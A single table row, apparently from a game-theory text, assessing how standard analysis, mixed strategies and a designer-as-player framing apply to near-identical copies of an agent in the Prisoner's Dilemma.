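| Near-identical copies | Unreliable. The standard analysis treats their choices as independent. | Unreliable. Copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma may get 65 each instead of the predicted 35. | Good if the copies don't share random numbers. Otherwise one could predict the other's coin flips. | Useful if the analyst treats the designers as the players and their programs as the strategies. |
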